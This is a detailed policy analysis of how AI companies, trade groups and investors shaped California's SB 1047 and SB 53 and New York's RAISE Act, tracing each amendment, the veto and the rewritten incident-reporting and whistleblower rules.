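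That agreement is weaker than it looks, because counting each partial success as half is arbitrary. The score falls to 25 per cent if only full successes count, and rises to 75 per cent if partial successes count in full. The sixteen items were also not equally important. A reader who cares chiefly about penalties before harm would conclude that Anthropic got most of what it wanted, while one who cares about state supervision would point to the audits, the guidance and the nine requirements for every protocol. Amodei described the protocol's details as up to the company, but those nine requirements limited its discretion.

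He complained that the legislature had not dealt with the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline or the breadth of the whistleblower protections. He also worried that the agency's power over auditors might indirectly bring back the detailed state supervision that Anthropic had opposed. Still, he thought the burdens were "likely to be manageable" and the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although Anthropic was "not certain of this". Wiener had made large concessions, but the cautious letter he received in return stopped short of endorsing the bill. Anthropic broke no promise, since it had committed to support the bill only if it got every change it asked for.

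### How much of this was Anthropic's doing?

The dates are consistent with Anthropic having influenced the amendments. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), a log of the bill's versions, shows one on 3 July and the next on 19 August, and Anthropic sent its letter between them. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes Wiener as saying that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry".

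Wiener had little to lose by making this admission, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than it looks. In August 2024 he was trying to get a contested bill through the Assembly, and it helped him to be seen listening to a leading AI company. He also mentioned "many others", which makes it harder to give Anthropic sole credit. Calvin attributes the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers, and says that both startups and larger companies had complained about the pricing rule. Trade groups had also objected to the perjury penalty, so Anthropic was one of several parties objecting to those two provisions.

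Some change to enforcement was also already planned. In June, five weeks before the letter, Wiener had promised the Assembly privacy committee that he would restructure the enforcement scheme with the judiciary committee. The committee's analysis doesn't show which direction he intended, so Anthropic may have decided the direction of the change. The final bill no longer allowed lawsuits over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurs, which Silicon Republic calls "a suggestion made by Anthropic". That is plausible, but most of the industry would have willingly suggested the same thing.

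The evidence that developers changed the bill is strongest for the clause on reasonable care. Anthropic had asked that the quality of a company's protocol be a factor in "determining whether the developer exercised" reasonable care. The final bill used the same five words and listed the protocol's quality first among the relevant considerations. Calvin describes the list of factors as new in August. The request was also unusual for a company, because it gave courts a way to hold developers responsible for weak protocols, while the trade groups were fighting the bill's liability rules altogether. Without a draft or a note from Wiener's office, the evidence isn't complete, but it is much stronger than the evidence that developers brought about the repeal of uniform pricing.

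Anthropic probably caused one change and plausibly shaped a second, the limit on penalties, which was the biggest change to the bill. Several of the other changes it sought and got might well have happened anyway.

### The companies that wanted no bill

On the day Amodei wrote to Newsom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener under the heading "OPPOSE". OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, for which federal agencies had the expertise. It said a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California, though states could still legislate on deepfakes or bias in hiring. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with the company "over the last several months", so OpenAI had had chances to suggest amendments, but his letter didn't request any. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't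 criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly true, but Kwon did object to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for national security risks. Amendments couldn't have resolved this objection because he opposed the state acting on those risks at all.

Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times' editorial board that the company shared Wiener's goals but worried about the bill's effect on open-source innovation. He called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (*This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). The remark suggests that Meta, too, had given up on editing the bill, although McKinley made it a week before the August amendments.

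The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long letters with little about whistleblowers. Google declined to discuss those protections with the outlet. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly specified which whistleblower protections it wanted to cut. Proposing amendments exposes a company to criticism that it could avoid by objecting only in general terms.

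Investors had fought the bill since at least June. On 1 July Wiener (2024) wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator to rebut what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" they had been making to startup founders. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder investment, weaken America's lead in technology and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry.

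The August amendments did not win over the trade groups. A coalition letter published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, CCIA (2024), acknowledged the changes on perjury and "the timing of training" but said they left most of the core concerns unaddressed, above all liability. In a joint letter asking for a veto, the trade association NetChoice (2024) and its co-signatories accepted that the bill's supporters had amended it "in good faith", but objected that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Changing a deadline or a penalty could not have settled this disagreement about where the law should intervene.

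Some critics outside the industry thought Wiener had listened to the wrong people. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. That isn't quite fair, because the August text added the permanent $10 million floor for fine-tuning and moved a planned public computing cluster to the University of California. But it left the original developer of an open model with duties over modified versions, the liability open-source developers feared most.

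### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, with 41 needed, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarises his objection as a concern about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, which had been OpenAI's main argument against the bill.

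None of Anthropic's requests dealt with Newsom's stated objection. Anthropic had accepted size and cost as the test for which models the bill covered, and the one change it wanted to that test, a threshold that could only rise, would have excluded even more of the models Newsom was worried about. NetChoice's complaint was closer to his point about how people use a system, but that doesn't show that the letter persuaded him. He may also have had reasons he didn't state. On the day the Appropriations Committee passed the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto it. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker that the amendments added "flexibility and clarity" but that the bill's basic design still had substantial problems.

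Wiener's concessions gained him little. They may have won votes in the Assembly, as a political scientist told the Los Angeles Times at the time, but the Senate had passed a tougher version almost unanimously. They moved Anthropic from not supporting the bill to cautiously preferring it to no bill. They were unlikely to win over OpenAI, which wanted no state law at all and so had more to gain from a veto than from any amendment.

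Anthropic's requests outlived the bill. The 15-day reporting deadline that legislators refused in August 2024 became California law a year later, in SB 53.

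## How did SB 53 come to match much of what developers wanted?

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to advise California on regulating the most capable AI models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published its final advice on 17 June 2025. The Senate had already passed SB 53, then a small bill on whistleblowers and public computing, by 37 to 0. Within weeks of the group's final advice, Senator Wiener drew on it to turn the bill into a successor to SB 1047.

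Developers had no seat on the working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) names 23 authors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie, and lists no outside reviewer as affiliated with an AI company. Two of the reviewers, Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, had previously held senior positions at OpenAI and Meta respectively, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Companies, like anyone else, could also comment on the draft the group released in March.

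The group endorsed no bill. Its general advice was "trust but verify", meaning that developers should publish how they test and secure their models, and people with no commercial ties to the developers should check their claims. The group cited the tobacco and energy industries as a warning, because companies there had known more about the harm they were doing than they told the public. It favoured making developers report serious incidents and letting users do the same. It also suggested that lawmakers consider protecting employees who report dangerous conduct that breaks no law. It cautioned against using a company's size to decide whether a law covers it, because small firms can build powerful models.

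Leading developers could also accept disclosure more easily than other kinds of regulation. Bommasani and colleagues argued that it would cost little because companies already produced much of the information for their own use. A law that followed this advice would therefore resemble what the companies already did, whether or not any of them lobbied for it.

### The July version

By July the bill had the main features that developers liked. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for a hearing on 16 July, large developers would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days. The bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be, created no new regulator, and didn't make developers liable for catastrophes.

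Soon after the working group released its report, Wiener wrote to several of the companies asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to the San Francisco Public Press, citing Politico.

The privacy committee then made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement. It added yearly independent audits from 2030 and a duty to alert the authorities within 24 hours to any incident that threatened lives. It lowered the toll that counted as a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Developers would also have to tell the state when a model first crossed a danger threshold they had set themselves.

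The committee openly took one of its changes from a developer. The bill had covered every developer above the computing threshold, and the committee limited it to those with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, which it called "a threshold recently referenced by Anthropic". Anthropic had described its proposal for a transparency regime on 7 July, nine days before the hearing. The committee presented the change as a response to the doubts of the governor's expert working group about relying on computing power alone, but the group had also advised against thresholds based on company size. The change directly benefited smaller companies, not Anthropic, which expected the law to cover its own models.

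### Thirteen cuts

The bill next went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which released it in a weaker form on 29 August. Amendments on 5 September weakened it further. Before the final vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

That phrase is good evidence that the bill's opponents together brought about the cuts, but it doesn't show which opponent wanted which cut. A 12 July letter helps identify who wanted some of them. In it, a coalition of CalChamber and other trade groups, including TechNet and CCIA, opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The table compares eleven of the cuts with the coalition's requests.

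| Subject | July version | September version | Did the coalition ask for this in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | No; the committee had not yet added audits |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million | No; it opposed thresholds based on size |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | No; the bill did not yet give amounts |
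| Whistleblower cover for contractors | Yes, for those working on catastrophic risk | None | In part; it wanted a separate term for them |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury | No, though it called the definitions vague |
| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Yes |
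| Definitions of risk | "Dangerous capability" separate from "catastrophic risk" | Merged, with new exclusions | Yes |
| Content of the safety framework | Procedures "in specific detail" | A description of the developer's approach | Yes |
| False or misleading statements | Banned if material | Exempt if reasonable and made in good faith | In part; it wanted proof of intent |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state | No |
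| City and county rules on frontier models | Not mentioned | Preempted | No |

The coalition's letter explains the technical cuts in the middle of the table well, but it explains much less about the first five cuts, which include the most important ones. Companies may have asked for those five in later letters or in private. But the governor's office also took part in the talks, and commenters on the working group's draft had already warned that few organisations were ready to audit AI developers.

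The coalition also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, wider rights to redact documents, and a clause freeing developers from responsibility for models that others had substantially modified, but legislators granted none of these. In September the coalition's members acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. Two other trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it outright. Groups that are still bargaining have good reason to keep objecting, so this opposition doesn't show that the industry got little.

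### What the main cuts did

An independent auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had followed its safety framework, and whether the framework was clear enough to judge that, since a company can't violate a framework that is vague enough. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days. In July the committee had compared developers who assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and it had chosen 2030 as the start date to give the auditing industry time to grow. Under the final text, a large developer has to disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to involve any. Removing the audits took out most of the verification in the "trust and verify" approach that the working group had recommended.

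Raising the revenue threshold created two levels of duty. A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue must still report incidents, but its transparency report can be little more than a product description, with the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The largest companies gain nothing from these lighter duties. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large, so by that count the threshold spared xAI the heavier duties.

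The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only the worst repeat offenders, and legislators raised the maximum for minor offences. In July the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly broke the law, created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first offence of that kind carried at most $1 million, and lesser violations at most $100,000 or $10,000. The September text has a single maximum of $1 million for every violation, with the amount depending on severity. Legislators also dropped a 30-day grace period for minor first violations. The trade groups complained that a company could now owe $1 million for a "possible paperwork error", for which the July maximum was lower.

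Critics have also misread SB 53's penalty, which applies when a developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The San Francisco Public Press divided $1 million by 50 deaths and arrived at $20,000 per life, but a developer that met those requirements and still caused a catastrophe would owe nothing under SB 53.

Legislators went further than the trade groups had asked when they removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The July version protected contractors and advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, and it stopped developers from using contracts to silence the outside firms that evaluated their models. The coalition objected to calling contractors "employees", which it thought could cause legal confusion, and suggested "covered person" as a term for both employees and contractors. Legislators instead wrote "covered employee" and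 left contractors out. Developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the change removed protection from people who are well placed to notice problems. The audits were also removed, so outside evaluators lost both a guaranteed role and their protection.

The best public evidence that companies obtained this cut, one of the major ones made in September, comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that insiders could do by revealing company secrets. Gandhi supported the final bill and defended the compromise, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the pressure.

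The same article overstates the loss in two ways. It reports that the working group had recommended covering contractors, but Bommasani and colleagues weighed the gain in accountability against the drawbacks of extra reporting channels and left the choice open. It also says that the law doesn't protect employees who speak up before harm occurs. As the Institute for Law & AI explains, any employee can report a violation of SB 53, and those responsible for handling critical safety incidents can also report a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. That danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so an employee who expects 49 deaths has no protection under that rule, and few people can estimate the toll of a future accident that precisely. The state's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, but the employee can also sue.

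### When thieves take the model weights

The September version narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a frontier model and the developer discovered the theft on 1 March, the July version would have required the developer to tell the state by 16 March. The September version doesn't require a report unless someone dies or is hurt because of the theft.

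By then a report may help little. Someone who controls a model's weights can train away its safeguards, as Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press. The thieves might wait months before using the model, and the developer might never learn that an attack had involved it. In that case, the developer would in practice never have to report.

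The new wording also weakened the 24-hour rule the privacy committee had added in July. That rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft that has hurt nobody no longer counts as one. A developer could know the thieves were about to launch an attack and still have no duty under SB 53 to warn the police. The bill also dropped the duty to report when a model first crosses a danger threshold, which would have given the state another early warning.

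Legislators had some reason to change the July wording, which covered any "unauthorized access" to the weights and so might have required a report when an employee opened the wrong file. But they could have excluded such cases without making reports depend on an injury. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June that made a theft reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". SB 53 itself has a similar test for models that deceive their developers, requiring a report if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and that test would have worked for stolen weights too.

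### The liability that dropped out of Anthropic's bargain

SB 53 comes closer to what Anthropic requested in July 2024 than the amended SB 1047 did. Companies decide what goes into their safety frameworks. They can publish redacted versions and keep the originals, and the state cannot demand the missing parts. They have 15 days to report most incidents, instead of SB 1047's 72 hours, which Anthropic tried and failed to change in 2024. Existing state offices handle the limited administrative work, and SB 53 drops SB 1047's requirement that cloud providers check their customers.

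SB 53's enforcement rules also closely follow Anthropic's earlier proposal. They allow penalties before any harm occurs if a company fails to publish its safety framework, breaks it or lies about it. Anthropic had accepted such penalties in 2024, and they make SB 53 stricter in this respect than the final SB 1047.

In exchange for lighter supervision, Anthropic had proposed that developers be liable if their poor safety frameworks contributed to a catastrophe. It argued in 2024 that this liability would make companies work out which precautions were effective. SB 53 adopted the lighter supervision without imposing a duty of reasonable care or liability for catastrophes. Victims could still sue under ordinary negligence law, but SB 53 gives them no new help.

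The July version of the bill already lacked this liability, so legislators didn't cut it in September. Wiener seems to have dropped it when he redesigned the bill after the veto. In July the trade groups, which had fought SB 1047 mainly over liability, thanked him for the change of focus.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last amendments. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", and said it would formalise what leading developers already did. It also argued that, without a law, companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company that already publishes a great deal therefore has a commercial reason to want a disclosure law, since its rivals would have to publish too.

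Anthropic took part in the drafting. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the company had provided "technical assistance". Anthropic also hired a Sacramento lobbying firm, Niemela Pappas & Associates. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, as saying the company had worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table". None of this shows which clauses, if any, Anthropic wrote.

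SB 53's resemblance to Anthropic's 2024 letter doesn't establish that the company shaped the bill, because most of the matching features have other plausible sources. The working group had recommended disclosure. A bill without a new agency would cost the state less and give the governor one less reason for a veto. The 15-day deadline is more distinctive. Legislators had refused it a year earlier and New York's legislature had just chosen 72 hours, but it appeared in Wiener's bill before the late-summer bargaining began. It plausibly came from Anthropic's request, though no published document links the two, whereas the committee's analysis does make such a link for the $100 million revenue threshold.

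Two of the September cuts went against what Anthropic said it wanted. In its endorsement, Anthropic called for developers to give more detail about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had just reduced the required detail and removed the attorney general's power to update the law's coverage. This is some evidence that Anthropic didn't seek those cuts, but it isn't strong, because a company risks little by asking for stricter rules when the text is almost final, and in 2024 Anthropic had asked for less precise descriptions of its tests.

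### OpenAI asks for an equivalence clause

OpenAI took its main request to the governor. On 11 August 2025, between the July version and the cuts, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed a broad equivalence clause in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Under the clause, California would treat a frontier developer as compliant once it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

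OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code. It had also committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on tests of its models' national security capabilities. Under Lehane's proposal, it could have satisfied California by following through on these existing commitments. He had a fair argument that federal agencies can run tests that need secret information, which a state can't. But under the wording of his request, a company that signed the Code and then ignored it would still have complied with California's law.

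The equivalence clause in SB 53 is much narrower. It applies only to incident reporting and accepts only federal rules that the state's Office of Emergency Services has designated. Signing the EU's Code doesn't count, and developers must still publish a framework and transparency reports. Large developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so OpenAI can reuse its work on the Code in the framework it must produce for California.

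The July version had no equivalence clause, so Lehane's letter may have prompted its addition. But the working group had also advised the state to align its rules with those of other jurisdictions, which explains such a modest clause equally well. Lehane also asked for smaller developers to be exempt, and the higher revenue threshold partly exempted them. But the privacy committee had cited the burden on startups in July, before he wrote.

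Google took no public position on SB 53. Meta, which had thought SB 1047 too hard to fix, called the signed law "a positive step".

### The records that stayed closed

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate passed it by 29 to 8 the next day. By the time Newsom signed it on 29 September, the San Francisco Public Press was trying to find out who had asked for the late changes. Mebust said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet. Wiener said on 17 September, less than two weeks after the last amendments, that he couldn't recall many of the details. When the outlet asked his staff who had made individual edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

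The outlet also requested the legislature's records. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the Senate Rules Committee released only letters that dozens of organisations and companies had sent to other committees. It disclosed no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that allowed but didn't require it to withhold them. The letters contain the positions that groups were willing to put on file. Any marked-up drafts or emails proposing specific wording would more likely be among the records the committee withheld.

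The governor's part in the drafting is just as unclear. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his staff could insist on changes in a way no company could. Companies could also lobby his staff, as OpenAI did, so Wiener might have received a company's proposed cut as a request from the governor. Even the withheld legislative records might not show who first suggested that developers need not report a theft of model weights until someone is hurt.

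## Why was New York's RAISE Act rewritten after the legislature had passed it?

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the bill could have kept a model off the market. As passed, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes with no meaningful human intervention.

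Before releasing a model, the developer also had to publish a safety and security protocol, put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if no one had been harmed. The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue.

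Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An earlier version, which the New York State Senate published, required yearly independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Neither provision is in the text that passed, so the governor didn't remove them, although the law firm Cooley lists both among the things the governor's amendments removed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), another law firm's analysis, also describes an audit duty.

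It isn't clear who did ask for them. Bores said he gave the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and another that December, and that some offered "very substantive engagement", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. But the audits were still in the bill after he introduced it in March 2025, so those exchanges don't explain why the audits were dropped.

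### Who fought the bill

The developers said little in public. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained the day after the vote that the bill was too broad and might be a risk to "smaller companies", according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Gounardes answered that this "misses the mark", because he had designed the bill not to apply to small firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not respond to the outlet. But Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York lobbying money on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Their spending shows that they cared about the bill, but not which changes they wanted.

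Trade groups were more open about their positions. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress were among those who signed the R Street Institute's letter against the bill, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. After the vote, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Governor Kathy Hochul for a veto. New York's own industry association, Tech:NYC, asked for less than a veto. One of its representatives said the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law, according to Dayen of The American Prospect.

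Investors paid for much of the public campaign. Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reports that the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz, announced its opposition in June. One of its contracts with a lobbying firm covered "hyperlocal activation services", including recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". Its Google ads against the bill appeared more than six million times. Bores complained that California venture capital groups had declined to propose edits when he was drafting the bill and were now spending money to defeat it.

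The San Francisco Public Press attributes the "champion responsible AI" campaign to Leading the Future, but disclosure records that Transformer examined show that the American Innovators Network signed the contract. The two groups are easy to confuse because Andreessen Horowitz backs both. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of the candidates, and it targeted Bores's run for Congress.

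Some universities were also connected to the opposition through the AI Alliance, which ran a small ad campaign against the bill. Its members include New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, alongside companies such as Meta and IBM, as The Verge pointed out in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. In a letter two days before the vote, the AI Alliance (2025) called the bill's duties "unworkable" for developers of open models, who can't control what other people do with their models, and called the computing threshold "arbitrary". Membership doesn't show that a university approved or paid for the ads, and universities had less at stake than the companies because the bill already exempted their academic research.

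Both sides also raised money for the governor. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her re-election campaign while she was deciding what to do with his bill. Ron Conway, a technology investor who backed Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, helped the governor raise money in San Francisco. The figures for the later spending on Bores's own race come from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

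| Who paid or raised money | For what | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Lobbying contracts in New York, 2025 | More than $250,000 | Transformer |
| American Innovators Network | Online ads against RAISE and other state bills, from June 2025 | More than $100,000 | Transformer |
| AI Alliance | Ads against RAISE, late 2025 | $17,000 to $25,000 | The Verge |
| Bores and other supporters of the bill | Fundraiser for Hochul, 3 October 2025 | Nearly $250,000 | San Francisco Public Press |
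| Ron Conway and Julie Samuels | Fundraising for Hochul | Not reported | San Francisco Public Press |
| Leading the Future | Campaign against Bores, up to June 2026 | $7.6 million | Brown and colleagues |
| Groups with some Anthropic funding | Campaign for Bores, up to June 2026 | More than $10 million | Brown and colleagues |

Nearly all of the millions spent on Bores's race probably came after Hochul had made up her mind, since Leading the Future's first ad against him ran in the week that she proposed her changes. The known spending on the bill itself was a few hundred thousand dollars, plus whatever Alphabet and Meta paid their lobbyists.

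### The replacement text

Hochul did not formally receive the bill until December, almost six months after it passed, as Berman and Oberfield (2025) note in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. By then California had enacted SB 53, which provided a finished alternative. On 9 December her office sent the sponsors a draft that replaced the whole of RAISE with California's text, with minimal changes.

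The journalist Issie Lapowsky first reported the story in Transformer after speaking to two people who had read the draft. One of them described Governor Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it." She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsors had about ten days to negotiate what concessions they could.

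Hochul signed the June text on 19 December, on condition that the legislature replace it. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*, the replacement passed the Senate by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so on paper New York seems to have had the stricter law in force for eight days.

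| Subject | Bill as passed, June 2025 | Governor's proposal, December 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Release of models with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Safety framework | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | How the developer approaches the risk | "In detail", how the developer "handles" the risk |
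| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, sooner if lives were at immediate risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at immediate risk |
| When the deadline starts | On learning of the incident, or on reasonable belief | On a definite incident | On determining that it happened, or on reasonable belief |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
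| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the financial regulator, able to make rules and charge developers for its costs |

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a higher penalty for repeat violations, firmer wording on safety frameworks, and a regulator with real powers. Some of these gains are slight. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, thinks the change in wording from "approaches" to "handles" may make no practical difference. The phrase "in detail" matters more, because it gives the attorney general a basis for challenging a vague framework. California's legislators had cut a similar phrase from SB 53 a few months earlier.

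Gounardes told City & State (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025) that technology and venture capital firms had tried to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us" and that the sponsors had fought back. He called the result the strongest law in the country. That was a fair claim in December 2025 about deadlines, repeat penalties and the regulator's powers, but New York's law has none of the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

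The sponsors' largest losses were the ban on release and the original test for coverage, which was changed from $100 million in computing spending to $500 million in revenue. A company with heavy investment and no product can pass the first threshold long before the second. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company.

Dropping the June bill's clause on distillation mattered less than one critic suggested. The clause treated some distilled models as frontier models. In distillation, a developer uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A person who had read the governor's draft complained to Lapowsky that dropping the clause "let China off the hook", since the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained models that way. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier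 models, so a company that stayed below that total by distilling would have been exempt anyway.

The AI Alliance's open-model developers got rid of the release ban but not the computing threshold. Hochul's signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, had also promised that developers could describe the limits of what they knew in incident reports if an unaffiliated outsider had modified the model, but the final law has no such clause.

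### What the 72-hour rule now covers

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' most visible success, but a change in one definition took away much of its value. The June bill required a report of any "safety incident". That meant actual critical harm or, even if nobody was hurt, any of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm": a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or leak of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use of a model.

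The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead uses California's definition of a "critical safety incident". Under that definition, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but it will probably be widely known by then. A model deceiving its developer is the only event that counts before any harm occurs, and only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

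The sponsors kept the bill's 72-hour reporting deadline but lost most of the events that would have triggered it. Suppose a developer finds that the filter meant to stop its model from helping with biological weapons has been off for a week, and that several users obtained detailed instructions. The June bill would have treated this as a critical failure of a technical control and required the developer to tell the state by that deadline. Under the final law, the developer would have to report the failure only if somebody got hurt.

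The San Francisco Public Press makes much the same criticism but gets two things wrong. It says a company must report before harm occurs only if it can foresee a catastrophe, and leaves out the rule on deceptive models, the clearest case where a fast report could still prevent harm. It also says Gounardes wrote his clause on stolen weights to avoid a flaw in California's law, the injury condition. California added that condition in September 2025, three months after New York's bill had passed, so he can't have been reacting to it. His spokesman said only that "we intended to close a loophole".

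The new office might reopen the question by trying to require reports of near-misses. It can consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency, but it is uncertain whether this power covers near-misses, because the law's own examples are milder, such as information about what happened after an incident. Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026. She said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by mid-November the office had opened registration for developers and the attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law.

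### How much of the law is California's?

The San Francisco Public Press reported that the provisions New York borrowed "match California's text by about 95%". It doesn't explain how it calculated this figure, including whether it compared words, lines or clauses, or how it treated sentences that differ only in the name of an agency. The figure also covers only the borrowed provisions, so it would be high almost regardless of what the rest of the law contains.

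A rough check of the whole text gives a lower ceiling on the overlap, about 85 per cent. The new article of New York law runs to 388 printed lines, and 59 of them are in two sections that have no counterpart in California, on developers' ownership disclosures and on the office's power to make rules. The 85 per cent figure assumes that every other line matches exactly.

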